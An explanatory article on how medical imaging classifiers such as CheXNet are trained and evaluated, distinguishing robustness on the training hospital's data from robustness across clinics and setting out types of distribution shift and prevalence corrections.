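# Weak and strong robustness of medical AI classifiers under clinical distribution shift

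## How a diagnostic classifier is built and tested

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, often an image, and estimates whether the patient has a particular disease. Researchers have built classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs, mammograms, photographs of skin and slides of tissue. Developers usually train them on existing images from a few hospitals. Doctors may use them at other hospitals, where the scanners, the patients and how staff record diagnoses can differ. Robustness is the degree to which a classifier maintains its performance despite such differences. Weak robustness covers new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training images, and strong robustness also covers other hospitals.

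CheXNet, a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that a Stanford group published in 2017, was built in the usual way. It is old for the field, but it is an especially useful example because other researchers later rebuilt it and tested it on images from other hospitals.

### From labelled X-rays to a yes or no

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described a program that takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a number between 0 and 1, which they call the probability of pneumonia. They used 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). No radiologist looked at the images again to label them for training. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, had assembled an earlier version of the collection and used text-mining software to extract disease names from the written reports that accompanied the X-rays.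 An image counted as positive if the software found pneumonia in its report and negative otherwise, even if the patient had another lung disease.

A program extracts this kind of label from a radiologist's report, and information is lost both when the radiologist writes the report and when the program parses it. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) point out in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that radiologists mostly record the findings relevant to the case and tend to leave out borderline ones. Partly for that reason, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to call such labels a "reference standard" instead of the common term "ground truth".

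The classifier itself is a convolutional neural network, a long chain of simple calculations on pixel values, here in 121 layers. Adjustable numbers called parameters control the calculations. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, who rebuilt the model to try it elsewhere, counted 6,963,081 parameters in their version. Rajpurkar and colleagues took their starting values from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and fed the images through in batches of 16. After each batch the training procedure compares the scores with the labels and nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces a penalty, the loss. For an image with score p and label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 otherwise), the loss is

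L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for a given image. A pneumonia image that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss before weighting, and one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes most. The weight w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set and w₋ is the share of positive ones, which compensates for the rarity of the disease. In the whole NIH collection, 1,353 images, or 1.2%, have the pneumonia label. At that rate the weights are roughly 0.988 and 0.012, so a mistake on one pneumonia image adds about as much to the loss as same-sized mistakes on 82 images without the label.

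The weights also make the score differ from the actual probability of pneumonia. Suppose that a fraction q of the images with a certain appearance carry the pneumonia label. The score that minimises the loss for those images is w₊q / (w₊q + w₋(1 − q)), which equals 0.5 when q is the average rate of 1.2%. The score can still rank patients correctly from least to most likely to have pneumonia, but a doctor who read 0.5 as an even chance would greatly overestimate the risk.

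Someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which a case is classified as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error does in the clinic. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme, where a missed case is the worse error, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases.

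### Training, validation and test sets

A network with seven million parameters can fit the quirks of its training images and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers guard against it by holding some images back. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided their patients at random into a training set (98,637 images of 28,744 patients), a validation set (6,351 images of 1,672 patients) and a test set (420 images of 389 patients). They used the loss on the training set to adjust the parameters. They made the adjustments ten times smaller whenever the loss on the validation set stopped falling, and kept the version of the network with the lowest validation loss. These choices favour a network that happens to suit the validation images, so its results on them slightly overstate how well it does on new ones. Developers therefore need the test set for the final evaluation, and should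 leave it alone until the model is finished.

The group also kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. The collection averages between three and four images per patient, and if a patient's images were split between the training and test sets, the network could score well by recognising patients it had seen in training. Tejani and colleagues ask authors to state whether they split their data by patient or by image, because a reader cannot judge a test result without knowing this.

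In machine learning, "validation" means tuning, as above, but in medicine it usually means testing a finished product. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, reviewed 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word only for tuning, 74 only for testing and 9 for both. A model described as "validated" may therefore never have been tested. Tejani and colleagues prefer the terms "internal testing" and "external testing", but the older terms are still in use. A validation set is used for tuning, while internal and external validation are tests of a finished model.

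### Why test cases resemble training cases

A random split assigns patients to the training and test sets by chance, so both sets have roughly the same mix of scanners, ages, severities of illness and report-writing habits. Ideally, the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every training and test pair of an image x and a label y is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution P(x, y). Under that assumption, the error rate on n test cases is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on all the cases that P could produce, and the estimate's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

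This is a strong guarantee, but it holds only for P. For CheXNet, P is roughly "X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center between 1992 and 2015, with labels mined from that hospital's reports". More test images from P would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to other distributions.

Papers often describe a randomly chosen test set as independent. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, consider this a misnomer because the training and test sets come from one dataset, even when no patient appears in both. They advise against random splits in general. Splitting a small dataset leaves too few cases for either training or testing, and with a very large dataset there is little overfitting to detect. They prefer to use all the data and estimate the overfitting by refitting the model many times on resampled versions of it. However,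 their demonstrations use a regression model with 14 predictors, and they acknowledge that refitting deep networks this way may take too much computation. For those networks they tolerate a split if both parts are very large, and a test set of 420 images is small by that standard.

### Measuring performance

Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, give a worked example in which 1,000 people take a screening test for a heart disorder, and 200 of them have the disorder.

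| | Disorder present | Disorder absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Test negative | 40 | 700 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 700 of 800, or 87.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 160 of 260, or about 62%.

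Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so they need not change when the number of sick people does. Positive predictive value uses both columns, so it changes a great deal. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disorder, the same test detects 8 of them and gives about 124 false positives among the other 990, and the positive predictive value drops to 6%.

Zech and colleagues' results show the same effect with real X-rays. Their NIH-trained model had a positive predictive value of 1.5% on NIH images, where 1.2% of the images carried the pneumonia label, and 40.1% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% carried it. The value was higher in New York because the label was much more common there, not because the model was better at recognising healthy chests (its specificity was 21.2% there and 24.7% at NIH). They held sensitivity at 95% in both places by using labels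 from each to set a new threshold. A clinic with no labelled images of its own has to keep the developer's threshold and can't check what sensitivity it gives there.

Accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is a poor measure when disease is rare, because a program that called every NIH X-ray negative would be right 98.8% of the time. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore compared CheXNet with doctors on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. Four Stanford radiologists relabelled the 420 test images, and the group scored each reader, human or machine, against each of the other four. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.005 to 0.084. The paper's claim that CheXNet exceeds radiologists is based on that difference, measured on images from the single hospital that had supplied the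 training set.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, but the most widely reported measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two diseased cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A version of CheXNet for 14 diseases, tested on a separate random fifth of the NIH collection, reached an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia.

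The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of disease. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give an example of poor calibration from outside imaging in *Calibration*. Two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease had almost the same AUC, 0.771 and 0.776, in 2 million British patients, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the second 206. They add that a model from a setting where disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer, which is a common result of moving from a university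 hospital to a regional one.

### Testing at another hospital

Distribution shift is a difference in statistical make-up between the training data and the data encountered in use. In the notation above, the new clinic has its own P. Kulkarni and colleagues list several sources of shift, including hospital procedures, equipment makers, image settings and patient populations. They also distinguish shift from overfitting, which is important when interpreting test results. Testing on held-out cases from the training hospital exposes an overfitted model, but a model that will fail under shift can still pass.

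Internal validation tests a classifier on held-out cases from the sources that supplied its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from a source not used to build it. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, connect the first with reproducibility and the second with transportability. Definitions of external validation differ somewhat. Mansmann and Ön count new patients from a later period as external, whereas the *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)* (2023) requires a different institution, so only its definition ensures that a change of hospital is tested. *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an internal test on 624 X-rays, 62.5% of them with pneumonia, and an external test on 190, 51% of them with pneumonia. External sets of that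 size are a recurring problem, and Collins and colleagues complain that many validation studies are too small to measure performance precisely.

They also doubt that any amount of testing could prove a model valid everywhere, since performance varies by place and over time. But they argue that a sound internal validation may be enough to begin with, without an external test, if the original data are large and represent the intended patients well. A model like CheXNet has trouble meeting the second condition because its images came from a single research hospital. Its AUC of 0.768 is a fair estimate of how it would do on more X-rays from that hospital, but it is unclear how much another clinic can infer from it.

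## What weak and strong robustness mean

A classifier is weakly robust if its performance holds on new cases from the sources that supplied its training data. It is strongly robust if its performance stays within a stated tolerance across a stated range of different clinics, devices, periods or populations. Each of these settings can have its own distribution, and a model can do well on P, the distribution behind its training images, and badly on any of the others. CheXNet was trained on NIH images, so its results on new NIH images are evidence only about weak robustness.

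### Other names for the distinction

"Weak" and "strong" are not standard labels for this pair. Learning theory has a near precedent for "weak" in *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), which calls a learning algorithm robust if its loss on a test case that resembles a training case is close to its training error. The paper shows that "a weak notion of robustness" characterises how well the algorithm generalises. This kind of robustness is a property of the training procedure, not of a finished classifier, so the word fits only loosely here.

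Several fields have established terms that come closer.

| Field | Closest to weak robustness | Closest to strong robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | i.i.d. generalisation | Out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) generalisation |
| Radiology | Narrow generalisation | Broad generalisation |
| Clinical prediction | Reproducibility | Transportability |

The radiology pair appears in Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability*, which summarises articles from a radiology journal. Narrow generalisation is good performance on data with the same distribution as the training set, and broad generalisation is good performance on data whose distribution may differ. Mansmann and Ön connect the clinical prediction pair with internal and external validation.

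Some authors use "robustness" much more widely. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* identifies eight concepts, including robustness to missing data, wrong labels and deliberate attacks. Only one, "external data and domain shift", is about moving a model to another clinic.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Official definitions of robustness tend to be loose. The European Union's AI Act, examined in *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no measures or thresholds. The paper reports that the European standard on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that says "a variety of circumstances"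 instead. Under the working definition in ITU's *Robustness* (2019), a discussion paper for a group on AI in health, a system should make no gross, unexpected errors under "slight changes" of its environment, or should at least handle them benignly, for instance by alerting its operator. None of these definitions would settle whether a particular classifier is robust. For example, a new scanner might seem like a slight change to the hospital but be a large one for the classifier.

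Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition with four parts that the user has to fill in. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as the AUC. The modifier is what changes, such as the clinic. The domain is the set of changes that count, for example four named clinics, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target. The target is robust if

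d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

where T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain, α the tolerance and d a measure of distance. The expression do(M = m) comes from the mathematics of causation and means that somebody sets the modifier to m, as opposed to merely finding it there. Nobody has to carry out the change, as long as the target would stay within tolerance if they did.

If the modifier is the clinic, the intervention is moving the classifier to clinic m, which changes the scanner, the patients and the labelling habits together. A claim about scanners alone needs a narrower modifier. Comparing two clinics would not settle that claim, because their patients differ too.

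Whether a model is robust can depend on the choice of target. When Zech and colleagues moved their NIH-trained model to Mount Sinai, its specificity changed by 3.5 percentage points and its positive predictive value by 38.6. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model is robust to that move if the target is specificity, but not if it is positive predictive value. The positive predictive value rose, but an absolute difference treats a rise like a fall. If only losses matter, d should count only drops.

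The choice of modifier matters just as much. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of convolutional networks that detect disease in images. Both studies measure robustness using the AUC before and after a change. In one, researchers trained a kidney cancer classifier on tissue slides and attacked it with images subtly altered to cause mistakes. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on the NIH collection. A good result in either study would not be evidence of robustness to the kind of change tested in the other.

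Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, make the tolerance depend on how serious errors are in the field of use. Freiesleben and Grote would accept less change in a tool for clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. This indicates which uses need a smaller tolerance but not how small it should be, so someone still has to decide whether a drop of 0.05 is acceptable in a clinic.

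### The average clinic and the worst clinic

Suppose a classifier has an internal AUC of 0.94, the tolerance is 0.05, and the domain consists of four clinics. The AUC must then be at least 0.89 at each clinic.

| Clinic | AUC | Drop from 0.94 | Within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.02 | Yes |
| B | 0.91 | 0.03 | Yes |
| C | 0.93 | 0.01 | Yes |
| D | 0.81 | 0.13 | No |
| Average | 0.8925 | 0.0475 | Yes |

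The average narrowly passes, but clinic D misses by 0.08. Freiesleben and Grote's condition has to hold for every m in the domain, so this classifier is not robust over the four clinics. It would be robust over A, B and C alone, or over all four with a tolerance of 0.13. A vendor could truthfully call it "strongly robust" on either basis, so the phrase is uninformative unless the vendor states the domain and the tolerance.

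An average can be useful to a health ministry that has to choose one of two classifiers for a national programme and may reasonably want the one that does better overall. The ministry should then weight the clinics by their number of patients, which can change whether a classifier passes. If clinic D examines half of all patients and the other three share the rest equally, the weighted average is 0.865 and the classifier fails. If D examines a tenth, the average is 0.909 and it passes. Adding easy clinics to the test also raises the average, even though the classifier does no better for patients at D.

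Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with estimates of uncertainty, which weight each scenario by how likely it is. A severe failure in an unlikely scenario barely changes such an estimate, but it means the model is not robust if that scenario is in the domain. The choice of domain therefore matters, because passing means little if the domain leaves out every difficult clinic, and perhaps no useful model will pass if it includes a clinic with very poor equipment.

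A classifier can also fail the worst-case criterion by chance. With 20 diseased and 200 healthy patients, an AUC of about 0.90 has a standard error of nearly 0.05 by the usual approximation, about the same as the tolerance in the example. The more small clinics one tests, the more likely at least one is to fall below the limit through bad luck. Before rejecting the classifier because of clinic D, one would want to know how many patients were tested there.

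Averages can also hide failures within a single clinic. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models whose overall diagnostic performance improved while they got worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest. The formula can reveal such failures if the domains are patient groups instead of whole clinics, but each group has fewer patients, so its AUC is noisier.

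### Whether weak robustness is robustness at all

Researchers disagree about whether good performance under P counts as robustness. According to Tamponi and colleagues, some work in computer vision uses "robustness" to mean performance on a held-out test set. The result in *Robustness and Generalization* also favours this broad usage, since it links ordinary generalisation to a form of robustness. Grote and colleagues instead apply the term only beyond the statistical guarantees for P, where researchers have to study it experimentally.

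Freiesleben and Grote give mixed answers on whether robustness applies in the i.i.d. setting. They first treat it as a setting where robustness can fail, because a dataset may be unrepresentative even of its own source. In their example, most of the COVID-19 patients in the training data are women, and the classifier learns to treat pelvis shape as a sign of the disease. Pelvis shape is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The test set has the same imbalance, so the error goes unnoticed. Later in the paper, however, they write that i.i.d. generalisation does not capture robustness and is a "necessary, though not sufficient condition" for it.

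Their formula does not imply this necessity. A program that gave every patient a random score would have an AUC of 0.5 at every clinic. The distance would always be zero, so the program would be perfectly robust under the formula despite being useless. Freiesleben and Grote deal with this by adding that an analysis of robustness only makes sense for a model that already generalises well enough. A usable claim of strong robustness therefore needs a minimum performance as well as a tolerance, for example an internal AUC of at least 0.90 and no clinic more than 0.05 below the internal figure.

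Much of this dispute is about what the word "change" covers, and the measurements are the same under either definition. Weak robustness is robustness over a very small domain if drawing a fresh batch of patients from P counts as a change, or a precondition for robustness if only a change of distribution counts.

If weak robustness predicts strong robustness, a hospital can pick the model with the best internal result and expect it to be the best elsewhere too. Earlier work generally accepted that models keep their ranking in new settings, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. The researchers in the MIT article found examples in which the best models in one setting were the worst in another. They trained thousands of models and used an algorithm designed to search for such examples, so their work shows that reversals occur but is weaker evidence about how often a hospital would meet one.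 Even so, it is a good reason not to choose between models on internal AUC alone.

### Degrees of difference

"The same source" and "a different clinic" are not the only possibilities. CSET describes five measures of reliability and illustrates them with a classifier that detects tumours:

- In-distribution performance is accuracy on images from the same sensor that produced the training images.
- Near-distribution performance is accuracy on images from sensors at other hospitals or from other manufacturers.
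- Out-of-distribution detection is the ability to flag cases that differ greatly from the training data, such as a new type of tumour.
- Uncertainty calibration is the agreement between the model's confidence and what turns out to be true.
- Adversarial robustness is resistance to images that someone has altered to fool the model.

The in-distribution measure corresponds to weak robustness and the near-distribution measure to strong robustness, at least for a change of scanner. Many machine-learning researchers would call images from another hospital out-of-distribution, but CSET calls them near-distribution. CSET's out-of-distribution measure tests whether a classifier detects that a case is unfamiliar, regardless of whether it can diagnose it. The ITU paper's definition similarly allows for a system that alerts its operator. A model that often flags images from a new clinic might be safe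 there but not very useful, and an AUC computed only on the images it did not flag would overstate its performance.

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, the technical work behind the CSET article, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks. These were classifying cancer in medical images, recognising animal species, and identifying land use from satellite images. Apart from a few exceptions that seemed to depend on the dataset, the five measures were largely independent of one another. For instance, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected near-distribution performance but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar cases.

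Each of the five measures therefore needs its own test, because a model that passes a more demanding one may still fail a less demanding one. Corso and colleagues also average the five into a single score, which can hide a poor result just as averaging over clinics can. A model with 0.95 on four measures and 0.40 on the fifth scores 0.84 overall.

*AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, which is about exporting models to poorer countries, argues that generalisation "is not a binary property" and depends on how the setting of development relates to the setting of use. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness a binary predicate. The two positions are compatible, because robustness has a yes-or-no answer only after someone has fixed the target, the domain and the tolerance. Before that, each clinic has a performance figure, and some clinics are more like the training hospital than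 others. Measuring how far a clinic's data are from the training data is a separate problem, especially for a clinic with no confirmed diagnoses.

### Why no model is robust to everything

No useful classifier can meet the "any circumstances" definition. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results in learning theory, to argue that every model's performance drops under some distribution. For example, the classifier with an AUC of 0.94 would have an AUC of 0.06 at a clinic where every diagnosis was the reverse of what it would have been at the training hospital. No real clinic is like that, but the example shows why a claim of robustness needs a limited domain. The random-score program would keep its AUC of 0.5 at such a clinic, because its performance never depended on the data.

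Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a different kind of limit, which concerns single images instead of whole clinics. Suppose a classification counts as robust only if, whenever the model gives it to an input, the model also gives it to every input within some fixed distance ε. Suppose also that the realistic inputs are path-connected, meaning that one can continuously change any of them into any other without producing an unrealistic image. Then the only robust classifications are trivial ones, which the model gives to every input or to none.

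The proof uses a chain of realistic X-rays, each less than ε from the next, that starts with one the model classifies as pneumonia and ends with one it does not. Because the model's classification of the first image is robust, it must also classify the second as pneumonia. The same reasoning applies to each image that follows, so the model must classify the last one as pneumonia too, which contradicts the starting point. The contradiction arises because any boundary between "pneumonia" and "not pneumonia" must run between two almost identical images.

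One could object that the realistic X-rays may not form a connected whole. Hornischer's main theorem does without that assumption and relies on four principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows the behaviour.
- Every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If the model does not show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is some input on which it robustly fails to show it.
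- If a behaviour is trustworthy, one can also trust that nobody can easily trick the model into it on an input where the model does not currently show it.

Together, these individually plausible principles again allow only trivial behaviour. The result most affects uniform robustness, where the same ε applies to every input. Hornischer considers two ways to avoid it, both of which give up the third principle. One lets ε vary between inputs, so that an image close to the boundary needs only a tiny margin, but he thinks this is too weak. The other replaces the sharp cut-off with probabilities, which he regards as a promising start.

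None of this rules out strong robustness across clinics. Under Hornischer's theorem, no answer may change within distance ε, whereas an AUC can stay within 0.05 of its original value even if the model classifies many borderline patients differently. Hornischer only sketches how his framework might extend to shifts between distributions.

A hospital that monitors a classifier over time can still miss a large decline that happens in small steps. If the AUC falls by 0.01 a year and the hospital compares each year only with the one before, it will never see a drop larger than its tolerance of 0.05, but after six years the AUC will be 0.06 below where it started. Freiesleben and Grote's formula avoids this problem because it compares every m in the domain with the original performance.

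## How data change from one clinic to another

A new clinic may examine fewer sick people than the training hospital, use an older scanner, or define the disease differently. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) argues that developers should normally expect a model to fail when it moves to a new site, partly because of how clinics generate their data. Differences between clinics affect the AUC, the threshold and calibration in different ways. A correction that suits one difference can make the model perform worse under another, so developers need to know which part of the distribution P(X, Y) has changed before they choose a correction.

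### Five kinds of shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) decomposes the data distribution according to which variables cause which. Besides the image X and the label Y, it uses a third variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy. The image is an imperfect measurement of Z, which is not observed directly.

They then ask whether the image causes the label or the other way round. Their test is to imagine that somebody digitally edits the image beforehand. If the edit could have changed the label, the image causes the label. This is the case when a dermatologist looks at a picture of a skin lesion and calls it "benign" or "suspicious". A biopsy result would be the same whatever anyone did to the picture, so there the disease causes the image. The joint distribution has three factors in either case:

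Disease causes image: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z | Y) · P(X | Z)

Image determines label: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) · P(X | Z) · P(Y | X)

The factor P(X | Z), which describes how the equipment turns anatomy into an image, appears in both lines, so the two lines contain five different factors in total. Each kind of shift is a change in one of them.

| Shift | Factor that changes | Causal direction | Nearest machine-learning term |
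|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | Image determines label | Covariate shift |
| Annotation | P(Y \| X) | Image determines label | Concept shift |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | Disease causes image | Label (or target) shift |
| Manifestation | P(Z \| Y) | Disease causes image | Conditional shift |
| Acquisition | P(X \| Z) | Either | Domain shift |

Population shift is the mildest of these in theory. Suppose developers train a classifier to reproduce radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, mostly from young patients, and a clinic with older patients adopts it. If radiologists at both places would read any given image the same way, P(Y | X) is unchanged, and a good estimate of it is still valid at the new clinic. The classifier stays calibrated, and its threshold still corresponds to the same probability of a positive reading. The AUC can still rise or fall, because positive and negative images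 may be easier or harder to tell apart in older patients. This reasoning doesn't apply to types of patient who were missing from the training data.

Prevalence shift occurs between a mammography screening programme and a clinic for women who have found a lump, because cancer is much more common at the clinic. If cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both places, the AUC stays the same, as do sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, but calibration changes. A model trained at the clinic would overestimate risk in the screening programme, where a threshold set at a 10% risk would correspond to a much lower risk.

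Acquisition shift includes changes in scanners, imaging protocols and the preparation of tissue slides. *Addressing unmet clinical needs in treatment-resistant breast cancer* notes that pathology laboratories differ in how they fix, cut and stain tissue and in how they compress the images. The effect on the AUC depends on how these changes alter the scores. If a darker stain raises every score by a similar amount, the patients stay in the same order and the AUC is unaffected, but the old threshold gives more false alarms and the probabilities are too high. If a weaker scanner blurs small signs of disease, the AUC falls as well.

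Under annotation shift, people at two clinics would label the same image differently. Castro and colleagues suggest that centres in an international project might use slightly different grading scales, or that trainees might label the images at one centre and senior radiologists at another. Suppose one clinic counts the mildest diabetic damage in a retinal photograph as disease and another does not. The classifier gives a photograph the same score at both clinics, but the classifier's measured AUC, sensitivity and calibration can all differ because the labels differ. The right threshold depends on which labelling standard is right, so the standard has to be decided first.

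The arrival of COVID-19 would have caused a manifestation shift for a pneumonia classifier built before 2020, to the extent that the new infection looks different in the lungs from bacterial pneumonia. The classifier's AUC and its sensitivity at the old threshold could both fall, and its probabilities could be wrong even if pneumonia were no more common than before. *RadEdit* (2023) distinguishes this from population shift, in which the anatomy changes for reasons unrelated to the disease. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct a manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed. They are almost as pessimistic about annotation shift, which may require relabeling some of the images.

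### Covariate, label and concept shift

Much of the machine-learning literature uses only three terms for changes in the data. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same, and concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift" as other names for label shift.

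These definitions overlap. Bayes' rule gives P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X), so a fall in prevalence usually changes P(Y | X) too. The same ambiguous X-ray is less likely to show pneumonia where pneumonia is rare. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines concept shift as a difference in P(Y | X), which literally includes this case. But it attributes concept shift to new diagnostic criteria, guidelines or outcome definitions and calls it the most severe form of shift, so the intended meaning must be narrower. The difference matters in practice because a simple formula can correct for a known change in prevalence, but no formula can correct for an unknown change in diagnostic criteria.

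*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives different scanners as a common cause of covariate shift. But covariate shift requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, and a new scanner can easily change it. For example, a faint grey patch that meant fluid on the old machine may be only noise on the new one. This is a good reason for Castro and colleagues to put scanner changes in a separate category. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* uses "concept shift" for the arrival of COVID-19 pneumonia alongside bacterial pneumonia. If the label were simply "pneumonia", this would be a manifestation shift in the table above. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model is robust to "covariate shift" or "concept shift" unless they know which factor changed.

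### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 moves from a hospital clinic where 20% of patients have the disease to a screening programme where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True positives | 180 | 18 |
| False positives | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |

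A positive result multiplies the odds of disease, p / (1 − p), by 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 in both places. In the clinic, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. In the screening programme, they rise from about 0.02 to about 0.18, which is a probability of 16%.

The same reasoning can correct the estimated risk of each patient. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the correction as a multiplication of odds. With log-odds, logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), it becomes an addition:

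logit p_new = logit p_old − logit π_old + logit π_new

Here π_old is the prevalence in the training data and π_new is the prevalence at the new clinic. If prevalence drops from 20% to 2%, every patient's log-odds fall by about 2.5, which divides the odds by 12.25. An estimated risk of 90% becomes 42%, and one of 50% becomes 7.5%.

Everyone's log-odds fall by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same and cannot be used to detect the need for a correction. A doctor who wants to act at a 10% risk could set the threshold at 0.10 in the hospital clinic, but would need about 0.58 on the uncorrected scores in the screening programme. Raising the threshold would lower sensitivity and increase specificity.

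The correction assumes that P(X | Y) is the same in both places, so that diseased patients look like the diseased patients in the training data, and likewise for healthy patients. It also requires the original scores to be accurate probabilities, which CheXNet's were not. Its weighted loss in effect balanced the two classes, so its π_old should be 0.5 instead of the actual 1.2%. This is common because developers often train medical models on more balanced data than clinics have, as Flores and colleagues point out.

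A clinic might get the new prevalence, π_new, from an epidemiological study. Otherwise it can estimate π_new from the share of patients the classifier flags, as Castro and colleagues also mention. In the example, the classifier flags 18 + 98 = 116 of 1,000 people in the screening programme. This share should equal 0.90π_new + 0.10(1 − π_new), and solving for π_new gives 2%. But the method works only if sensitivity and specificity have not changed. If a different scanner had lowered specificity to 0.88, the classifier would flag about 136 people and the estimated prevalence would be about 4.5%, more than twice the true figure.

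*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes another method, proposed by Saerens and colleagues in 2002, that estimates the new clinic's prevalence from the scores themselves. It starts with the training prevalence, corrects each patient's probability using the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. It needs no confirmed diagnoses from the new clinic, but it relies on the same assumption about P(X | Y).

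These corrections take little computation and do not require retraining the network. But according to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), researchers studying how to move models between settings have concentrated on new training methods and network designs and have given little attention to prevalence.

### When the mix of cases changes

Performance can also change when the prevalence is constant. Suppose a classifier detects 98% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. At a hospital where 70% of the diseased patients have severe disease, its overall sensitivity is

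0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70 ≈ 0.90

At a clinic where only 30% of them do, it is

0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.78

The classifier performs as well as before at each level of severity. But if the label records only whether a patient has the disease, P(X | Y = 1) has changed, because a typical diseased patient now looks less ill. Castro and colleagues call this a manifestation shift. If the label recorded severity, it would be a prevalence shift, because only the frequencies of the mild and severe classes would have changed. If a developer reports sensitivity separately for mild and severe disease, a clinic can therefore calculate the sensitivity to expect for its own mix of cases.

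A change in case mix alters the AUC, unlike a change in prevalence. Suppose the AUC for telling diseased people from healthy people is 0.99 for severe cases and 0.88 for mild ones. The overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of severe and mild cases among the diseased. It falls from about 0.96 at the hospital to 0.91 at the clinic because a smaller share of the clinic's cases are severe.

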